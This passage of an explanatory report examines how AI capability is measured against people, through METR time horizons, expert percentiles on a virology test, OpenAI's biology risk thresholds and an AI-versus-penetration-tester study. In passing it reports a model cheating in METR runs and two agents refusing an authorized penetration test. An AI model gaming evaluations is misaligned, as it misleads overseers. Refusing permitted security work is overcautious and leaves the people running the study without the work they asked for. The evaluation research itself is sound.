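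A horizon far above 30 hours, the length of the longest task, therefore reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than the model's ability. In an extreme case, METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) considered neither figure a reliable measure of the model's ability.

An 80% horizon reaches the limit of METR's task set later than a 50% horizon does. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length than of longer ones. But both horizons come from the same curve, so a shortage of long tasks can distort the 80% horizon too.

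METR based its September capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR (2026) used the results to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to improve exponentially in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, but models did worse when the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

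The longer tasks in the update raise the limit of what METR can measure, but human times are hardest to obtain for these tasks. If METR's new estimates of these times are no more accurate than its earlier ones, a task it rates at 100 hours could easily take a person 25 or 400 hours.

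## Placing a model among experts by percentile

Expert percentiles don't require completion times, so the shortage of timed long tasks doesn't affect them. The best-documented example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), presented in a 2025 paper by Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The questions are about what went wrong in a virology experiment or what to do next.

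### Writing and marking the questions

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test's makers recruited virologists by email and at a virology conference. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number as 57). Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

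The makers also dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a search engine. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The filter may have affected people more than models, because it removed the questions on which looking things up helps most, and no similar filter removed questions that a model could answer from memory.

Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that includes the test, a response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing therefore rarely earns credit. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, so a random one is right about 6% of the time, and with ten statements the chance falls to about 0.1%.

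All-or-nothing marking also makes differences in knowledge look larger. If every question had six statements and each judgement were independent, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right (0.78^6 ≈ 0.22), and someone who judged 87% correctly would get about 43%. The second person would score nearly twice as high despite being only nine percentage points better on single statements. A percentile avoids this distortion because it depends only on who scored higher.

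### Comparing a model with one expert at a time

Thirty-six virologists took the finished test. Few could know every technique it covered, so each named their areas of expertise and received only the questions in those areas. They could use the internet, according to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Their average score was 22.1%.

A model answers all 322 questions. The tester then compares the model's score with each virologist's, using only the subset of questions that virologist answered. The model's percentile is the percentage of virologists it outscores.

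SecureBio published these results in 2025. The last column is the number of wins out of 36 that matches each percentile.

| Model | Score on all questions | Percentile | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94th | 34 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st | 29 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th | 27 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, more than a year before the test results were available.

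Each percentile is the share of comparisons with experts that the model won, which can differ from its rank in a single group that took the same test. Suppose a model scores 44% overall. One virologist scores 35% on the hard questions in their field, where the model scores 30%. Another scores 50% on the easier questions in their field, where the model scores 60%. The model's overall score would place it above the first virologist and below the second, but it loses the comparison with the first and wins the one with the second.

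A reader can't convert a model's overall score into a matched percentile without the results for each subset. OpenAI gives 30.8% as the score of the virologist at the 78th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher overall, at 33.6%, but beat only 75% of the virologists on their own subsets, a difference of one virologist.

Matching helps the experts because each one gets only the questions they should be best at, while the model is tested in every specialty. If all 36 experts had answered all 322 questions, their scores would probably have been lower and the models' percentiles higher. However, the virologists chose their own areas, and some may have claimed techniques they rarely use.

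Small subsets also make individual comparisons noisy. On a 20-question subset, a virologist who would get 22% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 5% to 40%. Part of the variation among the experts is therefore luck, which pulls extreme percentiles towards the middle because a strong model will occasionally score below a lucky expert and a weak model above an unlucky one. The model's own score is steadier because SecureBio averaged at least ten runs of each model on the VCT in its 2026 tests.

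### What 36 experts can show

A different group of 36 virologists could have given o3 a different percentile. If the 36 were a random sample of the profession, the 95% interval for the share of all virologists whom o3 would outscore is about 81% to 99%. If the true share were 81%, the lower limit, o3 would have about a 2.5% chance of outscoring 34 or more of 36 virologists.

The interval is 64% to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58% to 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals for o3 and Gemini overlap, but both models were compared with the same people, so the comparison between them is somewhat stronger than the overlap suggests. In the clearest case, o3 beat everyone Gemini beat and five more people. If the two models were equally good, all five of those differences would favour the same model by chance about one time in 16. The scores on the 322 questions are better evidence that o3 is stronger,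 because a percentile ignores how much a model won or lost by.

A perfect result leaves more room for doubt than it seems to. If a share *q* of all experts would match or beat the model, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen experts does so is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The largest *q* that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect result is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model beats all 10 experts in a comparison, about 26% of the profession could still be at least as good as the model. With 36 experts, the figure falls to 8%. A model would have to beat about 300 experts without a loss to show that it reaches the 99th percentile, the "Exceptional" level in the scheme by Morris and colleagues.

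These calculations account only for random sampling error. Virologists who answer a recruitment email or volunteer at a conference may differ from those who don't, and testing 300 such volunteers would not remove that difference.

### The same score among different experts

A percentile also depends on how good the experts are and how much they differ from one another. If their scores follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *d*, a model with score *s* is at the percentile

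100 × Φ((*s* − *m*) ÷ *d*)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the centre. A model with a score of 40% would have these percentiles in three different groups:

| Experts' average | Standard deviation | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 10 points | 96th |
| 35% | 10 points | 69th |
| 22% | 20 points | 82nd |

The first row is close to the VCT, where an average of 22.1% and a score of 30.8% at the 78th percentile imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. The second row could describe a stricter group, such as people who have run a virology laboratory for ten years, or the same people with more time and better pay. Nobody has given the VCT to such a group, so it is unclear how much lower o3's percentile would have been.

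The low expert average is surprising because the experts were answering questions in their own specialties. The marking explains part of it. SecureBio adds that each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than the test's makers had expected. SecureBio suggests that the models do better because they have learned from the writings of the whole field.

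Experts who disagree with the answer key may simply work differently, in which case the percentile partly measures agreement with the question writers. The keys can't be arbitrary, though, because models from several companies choose the complete set of true statements far more often than chance allows, which they could not do if the answers depended on individual writers' habits. The models must have learned something that virologists share, but that shared view may not always be right. SecureBio's staff found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right about these, their correct answers are being marked wrong.

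### Why percentiles should not be averaged

A developer who averages percentiles from several tests to get one number can end up ranking models in the wrong order, even though the percentiles all run from 0 to 100.

A gain of a few points moves a model past many more experts near the middle of the group than near the top, so average percentiles can rank models differently than average scores do. Suppose expert scores on each of two tests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. One model is at the 50th percentile on the first test and the 99th on the second, and another is at the 75th on both. The second model has the slightly higher average percentile, 75 against 74.5. But the first model matches the average expert on one test and scores about 23 points above average on the other, while the second model scores only about 7 points above average on each.

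The average percentile also doesn't show where the model would rank overall. If the same experts took ten unrelated tests and a model scored at the 80th percentile on each, its average would be the 80th percentile, but its total score would be above the 99th, because hardly any expert is that good at ten unrelated things. When the same people took all the tests, the tester can add up the scores first and then calculate one percentile. When different people took each test, as in most biology evaluations, a combined percentile wouldn't be a rank within any group, so the percentiles should stay separate. Burnell and colleagues keep them separate in their proposal for ten mental faculties.

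### After the model has beaten everyone

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and outscored every virologist on the subset of questions that virologist was given. It was the second model to reach the 100th percentile, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group in June, scored about 54% and also outscored every virologist, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In September, OpenAI reported that SecureBio had measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

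The percentile can't reflect any of this improvement, because no virologist is left for a better model to outscore. A model's distance above the experts' average score still distinguishes the models. The experts' scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which puts o3 roughly 1.9 standard deviations above their average, GPT-5.5 2.7 above it and Astra 3.2. These distances are rough, because they compare the models' scores on the whole test with the experts' scores on subsets.

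A 100th percentile also doesn't always mean that the model beat everyone. On World-Class Bio, a 96-question SecureBio test of very rare knowledge, SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile but noted one exception in a caption, an expert who had answered only two questions. If that person got both right, no model could have outscored them. Leaving such a person out is reasonable, but a tester should set a minimum number of answers before looking at the results, because otherwise it is too easy to discard experts who outscored the model.

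SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score with a margin of ±0.3 points. This margin leaves out the uncertainty from which questions happened to be on the test, which for 322 questions gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. The reported margin is suitable for comparing models on exactly this test, but it is much too small for a claim about virology troubleshooting in general.

Readers also have to check which version of the test a score comes from. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the text-only part of a 279-question version, on which the expert average is 21.1%, so its results shouldn't be compared directly with scores on the full 322 questions.

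Models overtook the experts sooner on other biology tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below the human baselines in early 2023, then quickly passed them and approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests. The VCT was an exception at the time because even the best models still missed many of its questions. Expert percentiles on the VCT are no longer useful for measuring models, although their scores can still rise.

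### Percentile thresholds in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI uses expert percentiles to help decide how dangerous its models might be. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, has a "High" level in biology for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. As of September 2026, the company still took the score of an expert at the 80th percentile as an indicative threshold on three of the four tests it uses for this level. OpenAI gives these figures for Astra:

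| Test | Experts | 80th-percentile score | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

ProtocolQA Open-Ended tests whether a model can correct errors that its makers introduced into published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench is a similar test based on unpublished procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work.

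The threshold on the fourth test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, is a score of 80%, not a percentile. OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question, and those answers were right 80% of the time. This is a higher standard than the typical expert's score, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out when a group votes.

Astra passed that fourth threshold only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. Models decline some questions that could help an attacker, and counting these refusals as wrong would understate what a cautious model knows. Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right, which corresponds to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. Leaving the refusals out, as SecureBio does, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI counts them as right to get an upper limit on what the model might know. That is sensible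 for a safety threshold, but it would exaggerate the model's ability in a comparison with people, who don't get credit for questions they skip.

OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests and treated the model as High. OpenAI considers two of those three tests, TroubleshootingBench and the multiple-choice set, at or near the point where they no longer distinguish between models, and may retire them.

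An 80th-percentile threshold is convenient because OpenAI has to test the experts only once and can then compare each new model with a fixed score. But the reliability of that score depends on the group of experts. If 12 experts are a random sample, there is a 7% chance that none of them belongs to the top fifth of their profession (0.8^12 ≈ 0.07), in which case even the best score in the group would be below the true 80th percentile. With 36 experts, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

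For the VCT, OpenAI also compares a model's score on all the questions with expert scores on matched subsets. This is simpler than SecureBio's method and usually gives a similar answer. The 31% threshold no longer separates the leading models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already exceeded it.

Astra's result on ProtocolQA is more surprising. Astra scored higher on VCT than GPT-5.5, which beat all 36 virologists, but it fell well short of the 80th percentile among 19 scientists on ProtocolQA, which also tests laboratory troubleshooting. The two results are compatible because the tests differ in their questions, marking and experts. But they show that a model's percentile on one test is a poor guide to its percentile on another, even within the same field.

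OpenAI doesn't use expert percentiles for its higher "Critical" level, which concerns helping experts develop novel threats. In those tests, models predict unpublished laboratory measurements, such as how well bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for most of the tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Expert opinion about which scores would be worrying is a weaker basis for a threshold than measured human performance, but no group of people does this task as part of their job.

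### Ranking AI agents against penetration testers

Penetration testers are security specialists whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A list of questions can't easily represent their work, since much of it is finding out where to look. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) therefore had people and AI systems attack the same real network.

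The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals took part for a flat fee of $2,000 each. They received ordinary student accounts and were asked to work for at least ten hours. The AI entrants used the same kind of virtual machine and mostly the same instructions. They included several existing scaffolds and a new one, ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model launches other models to investigate several targets at once. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted.

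Each valid weakness earned points for its severity, from 1 for a merely informative finding to 8 for a critical one, and for the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. Participants who confirmed a weakness but didn't exploit it got none of the points for the difficulty of exploiting it, and lost a further fifth of that amount as a penalty. Lin and colleagues added up the points and ranked everyone on the total. Since they also published the two parts separately, a reader can check how much the ranks depend on the scoring rule:

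| AI entrant | Total score | People beaten on total | On severity alone | On difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 95.2 | 9 of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Three other AI entrants found nothing. Claude Code and a scaffold called MAPTA refused the task, and one called Incalmo got stuck early on.

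The AI entrants' ranks hardly change with the scoring rule. This matters because the people who designed the scoring had also built the winning scaffold, and their choice of rule could have favored it. The human ranks change more. One professional had the highest severity score of anyone but ranked only seventh among the ten people on difficulty.

The GPT-5 rows show that a percentile describes a model and its scaffold together. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when run with ARTEMIS, two of them when run with Codex, and none when run with CyAgent. The statement "GPT-5 is at the 50th percentile of penetration testers" would be true only of the ARTEMIS result.

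The second-place overall result is very uncertain. If the ten professionals were a random sample, a model that beats nine of them could be anywhere from about the 55th percentile to nearly the 100th. This range doesn't account for the result coming from the better of two ARTEMIS configurations, each of which ran once on one network. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 outscored five professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points, so one more minor finding by that person would have lowered this configuration's percentile by ten points. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for proper statistical tests.

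The short duration may have held the professionals back, since a penetration test normally lasts one or two weeks and a person still exploring after ten hours might find much more in the second week. The top-ranked professional had studied the network from outside before receiving a virtual machine, which probably helped. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, for people and AI alike. The study is good evidence that an AI system could compete with professionals over ten hours in 2025, but weak evidence of its exact rank among them.

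### Contest rankings

Hacking contests offer far larger comparison groups, because hundreds or thousands of teams may attempt the same problems. Larger groups reduce sampling error, but the percentile depends on whom the tester counts as a participant. Lin and colleagues mention two earlier efforts that compared AI agents with people in live contests.

If an AI system finishes behind 40 of the 1,000 human teams in a contest, it has beaten 96% of them. If 600 of those teams registered but never solved a problem, the same performance beats 360 of the 400 that really competed, or 90%. Many of those 400 teams may be students or hobbyists, so even the 90% would not be a percentile among professionals. Teams may also have one member or ten, and some stop after an evening while the AI system continues until the end.

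Lin and colleagues object that contests lack the realism of a live network, and their own results support this. On CyBench, a benchmark made of contest problems, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 beat five professionals with ARTEMIS and none with CyAgent. Contest problems come with a clear target and a hidden flag that proves success, so they give little advantage to a scaffold that is good at choosing targets and keeping track of a long search. Even a precise contest percentile can therefore be a poor guide to how the same system would rank against working professionals.

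## When hours and percentiles can be compared across domains

A model can rank very differently on two tests in the same field, and its time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between fields. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, and cites a researcher's remark that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. Both figures are lengths of time, but ranking them only makes sense if the testers measured comparable things.

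### Conditions for comparing hours

Suppose that a model has a horizon of 2 hours in software and 30 minutes in chemistry. A reader can conclude that it is closer to human professionals in software if:

- tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model in both fields;
- the engineers and the chemists who set the task lengths have a similar standing in their own professions;
- both suites contain tasks shorter and longer than the model's horizon;
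- both horizons refer to the same success rate.

If a model's success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, a tiny change in its scores moves the horizon a long way. Suppose the model improves at every task length by enough to turn a 50% success rate into 55%. Its horizon becomes 26% longer if its success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, but almost six times as long if the slope is 0.08.

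Human time can also predict difficulty in general but fail to do so over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's software tasks and found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. They therefore recommend checking both whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal steps in time correspond to equal steps in difficulty. METR's tasks pass the first check overall but fail the second. A model with a 5-minute horizon in chemistry and a 25-minute one in software might be about equally capable in both, if the chemistry tasks don't have a similar flat stretch. They also suggest plotting each model's chance of success at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes and 4 hours, which makes flat stretches visible.

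It is hard to show that experts in different fields have similar standing because professions have no common measure of skill. Five years of experience might make someone a senior programmer but a fairly junior virologist. If the chemists in the example were among the best in their field and the engineers were average, the chemistry tasks would take less time, and part of the fourfold gap would come from the difference in skill between the two groups.

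*Think Fast* fitted a separate horizon for each of its benchmarks. Most were within about a factor of ten of the model's overall horizon, but benchmarks with longer tasks tended to produce longer horizons for the same model. A gap of less than tenfold between two fields could therefore arise just because one test has longer tasks.

Horizons can't be compared across domains at different success rates. A comparison at the same rate supports a conclusion about that rate only, because the order can reverse at another rate if the slopes differ. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 2 hours in software, with a slope of 0.6, and 1 hour in mathematics, with a slope of 1.4. Its 80% horizon would then be shorter in software (24 minutes) than in mathematics (30 minutes).

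### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores, using the method for overall scores where it had nothing more detailed. Many of the benchmarks had no human baselines, so METR had to find task lengths elsewhere:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research | Timed baseliners for most tasks |
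| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Average of two experts' time annotations |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | An author's own times on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | An author's division of the exam time |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | An author's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
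| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance divided by an assumed speed |

Thomas Kwa is the author in three of these rows. He had taken the AIME, an American mathematics contest, four times at school, and he got 24 of the 28 MATH questions right. For LiveCodeBench, he used times he remembered from practising for job interviews. The reference group for these benchmarks is therefore essentially one well-qualified person.

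The AIME lengths show how much such choices matter. The exam has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, so the times range from about 5 to 24 minutes. He then adjusted for failure by dividing each question's time by the success rate of a contestant who gets about 10 questions right, roughly one of the best 250 in the country. Such a contestant solves the last question one time in ten, so its length becomes 4 hours, longer than the whole exam. METR made a similar adjustment for MATH and OSWorld but not for its own suite, and acknowledges that the difference may make its software horizons too short compared with the others.

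For Tesla's driving system, METR used reports of how far cars travel before the driver has to intervene. It counted an hour of driving without an intervention as success at a one-hour task. If the risk of an intervention is constant, the 50% horizon is the average time between interventions multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69). A car that averages an hour between interventions has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

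METR left a benchmark out of the main comparison if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. At that slope, making a task ten times longer lowers a 50% chance of success only to about 30%. METR also dropped some models with slopes below 0.25.

The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months.

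The horizons for science, mathematics and software span about a fourfold range, which is too small to rank the fields. A different reference group or a different treatment of failures could easily change a horizon by that much. The study is better evidence that all three horizons had reached roughly the same order of magnitude.

The gap in computer use is probably real, but its size is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume a slope. If all the tasks were equally long and a model solved 25% of them, a slope of 0.6 would put its horizon at 1/3.6 of the task length. Even a very steep slope could lengthen that horizon by at most a factor of 3.6, which would still leave at least an 11-fold gap out of 40. Familiarity could matter more. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of a codebase, and people who record a computer-use demonstration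 may already know what to click. If so, their times are shorter than a newcomer's would be, which makes the horizons shorter too.

It is also unclear whether short horizons in computer use reflect poor reasoning. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined. Models' horizons were also short on WebArena, but poor clicking is a less convincing explanation there because models can read the page's structure as text.

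The results don't extend to work in general. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in these benchmarks. Benchmark developers also tend to choose tasks that are cheap to run and score, and perhaps fields where they expect progress soon. Such tasks are easier to train on than most work, so the horizons may be longer and grow faster than in the fields METR couldn't include.

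### Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty

Video-MME failed METR's test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.15. Extending the curve to 50% accuracy gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the longest videos last an hour.

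The length of a video isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it, because people can skip ahead and most of a long video may be irrelevant. To account for this, METR used CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer, and ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't require more steps than questions about short ones. Timing people on the questions might reveal a stronger link between human time and success rate, but METR couldn't find such data.

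Price also fails to predict which jobs a model can do, at least on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs. Expensive jobs should take more hours, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 didn't correlate significantly with price. Kwa, writing later for METR, couldn't explain this. One guess is that prices depend on urgency or on how few people want the job. Whatever the reason, an employer can't multiply a model's time horizon by an hourly wage to find out which jobs it can do.

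Human completion time can also stop predicting difficulty as models improve. In METR's analysis of GPQA Diamond, the link between expert time and difficulty looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model answers nearly everything correctly, its few remaining errors may come from faulty answer keys, a cause METR suggested but had not tested, or from odd gaps in its knowledge. Neither has much to do with how long a question takes an expert. The benchmark also has few questions and a narrow range of completion times, so any estimate of the link is uncertain. METR concluded that it couldn't reliably measure the best models' time horizons on this benchmark.

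Difficulty rises much faster with completion time for the contest problems in LiveCodeBench than for ordinary programming tasks. In Kwa's times, hard problems take five times as long as easy ones, but they would have to take about forty times as long for the slope to match the one on METR's own suite. This implies a slope of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length, such as requiring a clever idea. A horizon on LiveCodeBench is well defined, but it only describes contest problems.

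### Newer results for office work and science

The largest newer study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers thousands of tasks from across the economy, drawn from a US government catalogue of work tasks and limited to those for which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. Forty-one models answered about 12,000 written examples. People with experience in the relevant job judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits, and estimated how long the task takes a person.

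The models' success barely depended on the length of the task. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, which is far below METR's limit of 0.25. The slope for METR's software data, calculated the same way, was four times as steep.

The pooled curve has a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 seconds. Neither figure is useful, because the success rate stays fairly close to 60% over nearly the whole range of task lengths.

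The slopes also varied widely between fields. Per tenfold increase in task length, Mertens and colleagues found slopes of 0.29 in computing and mathematics, 0.24 in the life, physical and social sciences, and 0.06 among healthcare practitioners. In about half the job families, the slope was not significantly different from zero. They conclude that the relationship between length and success doesn't carry over from one domain to another. This suggests that hours would be a weak measure of how hard written biology tasks are for models, although the science category also includes physics and social science and leaves out laboratory work.

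Errors in the estimated times make a slope look flatter. However, Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data. METR's estimators were typically off by a factor of about two, so errors alone are unlikely to explain it. The format of the tasks is a more plausible cause. The prompts included all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. If a 20-hour task can be done in 700 words, much of the human time may go into gathering material that the model received in the prompt. This remains possible even though most answers were well below the limit.

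Flat curves also turn small gains in success rate into large gains in task length. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. But the success rate rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. With a steeper slope of 0.6, the same improvement in the odds would double task length only every 20 months. They therefore prefer to report the change in success rates. For the same reason, a shorter doubling time in one field doesn't show that models are improving faster there.

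The leading models score 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, the computer-use test that METR studied. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is much harder. It contains 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and a company's rules, and the best model completed 20.6% of them. Two annotators timed each task to estimate how long it would take a skilled user.

The models did worse on longer tasks in this test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones. But 44% of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes were also hard for the models, with average partial scores below 0.3, and only 11% were easy. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but a model that works from occasional screenshots clicks where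 the pop-up used to be.

Estimating a 50% horizon would require guesswork, since the models scored far below 50% even on the shortest group of tasks. If they succeed on 22% of 30-minute tasks and the slope is 0.6, the horizon is about 7 minutes, roughly a hundredth of METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in software. The gap was similar in 2025. But the many failures on short tasks suggest a flatter slope, which would make the horizon even shorter. The benchmark is better evidence that computer use still lags behind software than of the size of the gap.

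*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a potentially much cheaper way to obtain task lengths in new fields. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' results, then converts this into human time using tasks for which human times exist. However, the method assumes that the tasks people take longer to do are also harder for models, so the lengths it predicts can't be used to test whether this is true. For example, if models did badly in a field because they struggle with moving pop-ups, the method would predict that the tasks in that field take people a long time.

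### Conditions for comparing percentiles

Percentiles avoid most of these problems because they don't use task lengths. One field's test can also have harder questions than the other's, as long as the experts and the model in each field answer the same ones. To say that a model ranks higher among virologists than among chemists, a tester needs experts with a similar standing in both professions and similar rules about time, resources and specialties. The tester also needs enough experts to estimate both ranks, and can't compare the ranks if the model beats every expert in both fields.

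The results in virology and hacking don't meet these conditions. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists, and the best system in the university hacking study beat nine of ten professionals. The virologists answered questions from their own specialties, while the professionals had ten hours to explore a whole network. The possible range for the virology result, 81% to 99%, also falls within the range for the hacking result, 55% to nearly 100%.

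Even a fair comparison of percentiles compares only ranks. A model that scores 10 points above the experts' average is at the 98th percentile if the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and at the 69th if the standard deviation is 20. Suppose the first case is radiation safety, where everyone learns the same rules, and the second is experimental design, where people vary a lot. The model ranks higher among the safety experts, but it beats the average expert by 10 points in both fields, and replacing an average safety expert with the model might make little difference.

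Part of the spread in experts' scores may also be luck, especially on short tests. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above the experts' average, based on the spread of their true abilities. On a perfectly reliable test, it would be at the 98th percentile. If luck accounted for half the variance in the experts' scores, their standard deviation would be √2 times larger, and the same model would be at the 92nd percentile. A strong model can therefore get a higher percentile in one field than in another because the test is longer, even if its ability is the same in both.

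Testers can help readers see whether a difference in percentile comes from the model's score or from the spread of the experts' scores by publishing the experts' average score, their standard deviation and the number of experts.

### Converting one scale into the other

A horizon in hours and a percentile both compare a model with people, so it might seem possible to convert one into the other. This requires knowing how much experts differ in speed. METR's estimate for individual attempts is a log-normal spread of 0.78. If all of that variation is due to skill, an expert who is *z* standard deviations faster than the typical person needs

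time = *t* × e^(−0.78 × *z*)

for a task of length *t*. The top tenth of experts starts at *z* = 1.28, where the time is 37% of the typical one. A 4-hour task would take such a person about 1.5 hours. If every task shrinks by this factor, a model with a 4-hour horizon measured against typical experts has a 1.5-hour horizon measured against someone at the 90th percentile.

But that only changes the reference group, and the result is still in hours. To get a percentile, a tester must also decide how long the experts may work. Within *L* hours, a typical expert can finish tasks up to *L* hours long, and an expert who is twice as fast can finish tasks up to 2*L*. A model with horizon *h* outranks everyone whose limit is below *h*:

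percentile = 100 × Φ(ln(*h* ÷ *L*) ÷ 0.78)

As before, Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. A model with a 4-hour horizon would have these percentiles:

| Time allowed to experts | Model's percentile |
|---|---|
| 1.5 h | 90th |
| 2 h | 81st |
| 4 h | 50th |
| 8 h | 19th |
| 16 h | 4th |

The same model therefore looks like an expert or a beginner depending on the time limit. Ngo's definition of a *t*-AGI specifies both a percentile and a time limit, and the table shows why it needs both.

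The table generously assumes that each expert has the same relative speed on every task and fails only by running out of time. In reality, some of the variation comes from luck or from whether a person knows a particular tool. If skill accounts for half of the variance, the spread in skill is 0.55 instead of 0.78. The expert at the 90th percentile then needs about 2 hours for the 4-hour task, and the model falls from the 19th to the 10th percentile among experts with 8 hours.

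Converting a percentile to hours is even harder. The virology test recorded which answers were right, but not how long a typical virologist would need to reach them. Assuming that virologists' times are spread like those of METR's programmers would be a guess. Without the distribution of experts' times in virology, o3's 94th percentile can't be converted to hours.

### The length at which models and people are equally reliable

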